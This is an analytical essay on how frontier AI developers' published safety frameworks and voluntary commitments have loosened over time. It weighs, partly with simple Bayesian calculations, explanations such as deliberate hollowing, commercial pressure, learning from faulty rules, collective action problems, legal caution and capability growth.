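Other studies score companies at a single moment. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to write safety frameworks, and twelve have published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

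Low scores show that the frameworks are thin, but not that they are getting thinner. Stelling and colleagues could compare successive versions of only two companies' frameworks, and both became vaguer. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of what it publishes. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues are cautious about what these changes show, because a company may simplify a public document while improving what it does in private.

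Compliance with an older set of promises also varies widely. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of sixteen companies had met them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

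Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024 and scored each company once, so their results can't show whether compliance rose or fell. They also counted only what companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored high even though, by Stein-Perlman's account, it had by then failed to carry out the audits in its own framework, so a high score on one list of promises doesn't rule out neglect of another.

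The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to tracking change because the institute repeats it about twice a year. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The experts also found that these three and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The four competitors are more likely to have changed the same costly promise for a shared reason than through unrelated drafting errors.

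The grades are a poor measure of change. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The set of companies also changed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists eight companies in the winter edition.

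Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the old and new texts.

### How little a run of changes proves

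Suppose a critic examines eight revisions and finds that six loosened the rules. To see how strongly this supports deliberate hollowing, one has to ask how likely the result would be under each explanation. Assume that a company trying to empty its rules loosens them in 80 percent of revisions, and that an honest company does so in 50 percent. The evidence shifts the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

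(0.8⁶ × 0.2²) / 0.5⁸ ≈ 2.7

The evidence makes it meaningfully more likely that developers deliberately emptied their commitments, but it is far from proof. A reader who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give this one a 73 percent probability, and a reader who started at 20 percent should move to 40 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the eight revisions are independent, but companies copy each other, answer to the same laws and compete for the same customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards within about six months, and it would be a mistake to count that as three pieces of evidence. If shared causes leave only four independent changes, three of them looser, the factor drops to about 1.6, and the reader who began at even odds would end at 62 percent.

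The assumption about honest companies matters even more. Both OpenAI and Anthropic described their first frameworks as early attempts, and a company that starts with very ambitious rules may mostly loosen them as it learns how burdensome they are. Zhu notes that no theory predicts that revisions will balance out.

| Revisions that loosened the rules | How often an honest company loosens | Shift in the odds of deliberate hollowing |
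|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 50 percent | 2.7 times higher |
| 3 of 4 | 50 percent | 1.6 times higher |
| 9 of 12 | 50 percent | 4.4 times higher |
| 6 of 8 | 75 percent | Slightly lower (0.94) |

The third row uses Zhu's finding that companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened in nine of twelve revisions. It counts revisions rather than clauses because a few people rewriting one document can change fifty clauses for a single reason. Treating the 306 changed clauses as independent would multiply the odds by about 50 quadrillion, an implausible figure.

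The choice of examples can produce a pattern by itself. A company might loosen ten rules and tighten ten, while journalists and watchdogs report eight of the loosened rules, because those make news, and two of the tightened ones. The public then sees ten changes, eight of which loosen the rules. This matches the result of the calculation above for a company trying to empty its rules.

The seventeen changes in the opening table have the same weakness. OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite takes up three rows, but it could have taken up one or ten. Counting each revision once would leave six looser changes, three tighter and four mixed. Zhu avoids this problem within a document by tracing every commitment in it. But this method distinguishes a punctuation change in a security rule from the end of a pause commitment only by whether each is "material", and it counts all material changes equally.

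### Why timing and replacements are better evidence

A change made just before a rule would bind can be as strong a sign of self-serving revision as several ordinary changes. Suppose 15 percent of honest revisions and 60 percent of self-serving ones come in the month before a release they make easier. A change with that timing then multiplies the odds of self-serving revision by four, about as much as three independent loosened rules would. Anthropic's narrower security standard took effect eight days before the release that depended on it, so it deserves more attention than its length suggests.

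The timing of a revision is much weaker evidence when a company releases models constantly, because almost any revision will then come shortly before a release. Suspicious timing can also have an innocent explanation, since a company may discover a rule's faults only when it applies the rule.

The loss of protection is harder to explain innocently. A company that finds a test faulty has a reason to repair it, unless it wants to avoid the result. OpenAI's new way of judging safeguards improves on the old one, which supports the view that it was repairing a faulty test, but the lack of a pass mark does not. Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with reports that do not require it to stop, although it announced this openly.

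We can also track whether a developer keeps the commitments that replace its old ones. Anthropic met most of its Roadmap's goals in the first eight months, though it retired the one on alignment. If it had offered the Roadmap and its Risk Reports merely to soften the loss of the pause commitment, we would expect it to neglect them once the criticism faded. So far the record suggests that Anthropic takes the new duties seriously, which makes deception less likely but doesn't make the duties any stronger.

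### Six explanations and what each predicts

The explanations below overlap, and a single revision may have several causes, but they lead to different predictions about which rules will weaken and what will happen next.

| Explanation | Rules that should loosen | When | What should replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate hollowing | Those about to block something the company wants | Just before they bind | Little, under the same name |
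| Unplanned erosion under commercial pressure | Those that cost money or time | When competition or fundraising gets harder | Cheaper duties, such as reporting |
| Learning from badly drafted rules | Those that experience has shown to be faulty | After evidence of the fault | A better rule for the same danger |
| Collective action problem | Those that hurt a company if it follows them alone | When rivals are close and regulation stalls | Conditional promises and calls for laws |
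| Legal caution | Precise promises that a state could enforce | Around the time laws take effect | Vaguer wording, or the legal minimum |
| Rules overtaken by capability | Tests and thresholds that models have outgrown | As models approach them | Harder tests and new thresholds |

OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule and Anthropic's narrower security standard fit best with the explanation that the companies deliberately emptied their commitments. The competitor clause that Anthropic left out of its change log in 2024 fits too. Anthropic's disclosure to prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research fits much less well, because a company trying to escape its rules would probably not have volunteered that during a share sale. OpenAI likewise made its Critical threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach, and then announced that Astra had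 reached it.

Commercial pressure explains more of the record than anything else. It accounts for the end of the profit cap, the return to military work, and OpenAI's neglected audits. It also explains why duties to publish have grown while duties to stop have shrunk. But nearly every rule burdens the business in some way, so almost any loosened rule can be attributed to commercial pressure. The explanation is easier to test by its prediction that companies won't make large sacrifices unless forced to. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic's training delay that November count against a strong version of it. They are compatible with a weaker one, in which competition erodes written promises but leaders still sometimes choose to make such sacrifices.

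Learning from experience is a good explanation for many changes to tests, such as the end of OpenAI's testing at every doubling of computing power and Anthropic's repeated clarifications of its research threshold. But if inexperience were the main problem, frameworks should be weakest where nobody yet knows what to do. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance, even though banks and nuclear plants have had risk officers and internal audits for decades. The median governance score was 20 percent, while a company that combined the best practices of all the companies would score 75 percent. Learning also does little to explain why OpenAI's framework stopped promising the board a monthly risk report.

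Anthropic has a subtler argument from experience. As Williams and Freund describe it, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. If so, Anthropic should have become more willing to make such admissions after February 2026, and nine months later it made one. This supports the argument only modestly. By then, the admission also had much milder consequences, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical while its own rule requiring a halt was still in force, so a demanding rule doesn't always prevent such an admission.

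The collective action problem best explains the pause commitment and the competitor clauses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support slowing or pausing, but only if their competitors agreed to do the same on verifiable terms. We would expect this from companies that fear stopping alone. But such a company could still take steps that put it at little disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic set a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals and require board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Version 3.0 of its policy included neither measure.

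The same two analysts worried that other companies would use Anthropic's withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return. Six weeks later Meta replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models. But the same revision added 57 commitments by Zhu's count, and Meta stated the rule change openly in its log. A rewrite of that size was probably under way before Anthropic acted, so the timing is poor evidence that Anthropic's withdrawal caused Meta's revision.

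At least one change is a clear case of legal caution. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and mentioned aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations" in its change log. The European code of practice requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft seems to have lowered its voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

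The law cannot be the main cause, though, because companies had loosened many of their rules before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Of the commitments changed before that date, Zhu found that 78 percent were weakened, compared with 72 percent of those changed afterward. The comparison rests on few revisions and leaves out the separate documents that companies wrote for regulators, where lawyers' caution should be most visible. Anthropic lists the changes to one such document, its compliance framework, but has taken down the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't easily check the list against them.

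Growing capability explains why Anthropic gave up on a threshold that its models were about to reach and why OpenAI needed safeguards for Astra before it had written the standard. A deliberate effort to empty the commitments would produce much the same timing, so the dates can't show which explanation is right, though the new text sometimes can. A company whose models have outgrown a test needs a harder one, and OpenAI's wider monitoring of training is the sort of response one would hope for. By contrast, xAI's framework had allowed release only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular benchmark, and the June 2026 version says in general terms that xAI will judge whether each risk is acceptable. More capable models might make that benchmark useless, but that doesn't explain why xAI didn't replace the limit with another number.

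Commercial pressure and the fear of pausing while competitors continue therefore explain most of the demanding promises that companies gave up, and learning explains many of the changes to their tests. An intent to empty the commitments remains a serious possibility for a few changes that made the next release easier or were missing from a change log, though hurried drafting could explain some of those too. OpenAI's promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework will test these explanations better than any of the past changes. If the company has mainly been learning, the new edition should specify what safeguards a Critical model needs and how well they have to work. If commercial pressure has been weakening the rules, the new edition will probably describe more monitoring and reporting but let OpenAI's leadership decide which safeguards are good enough.
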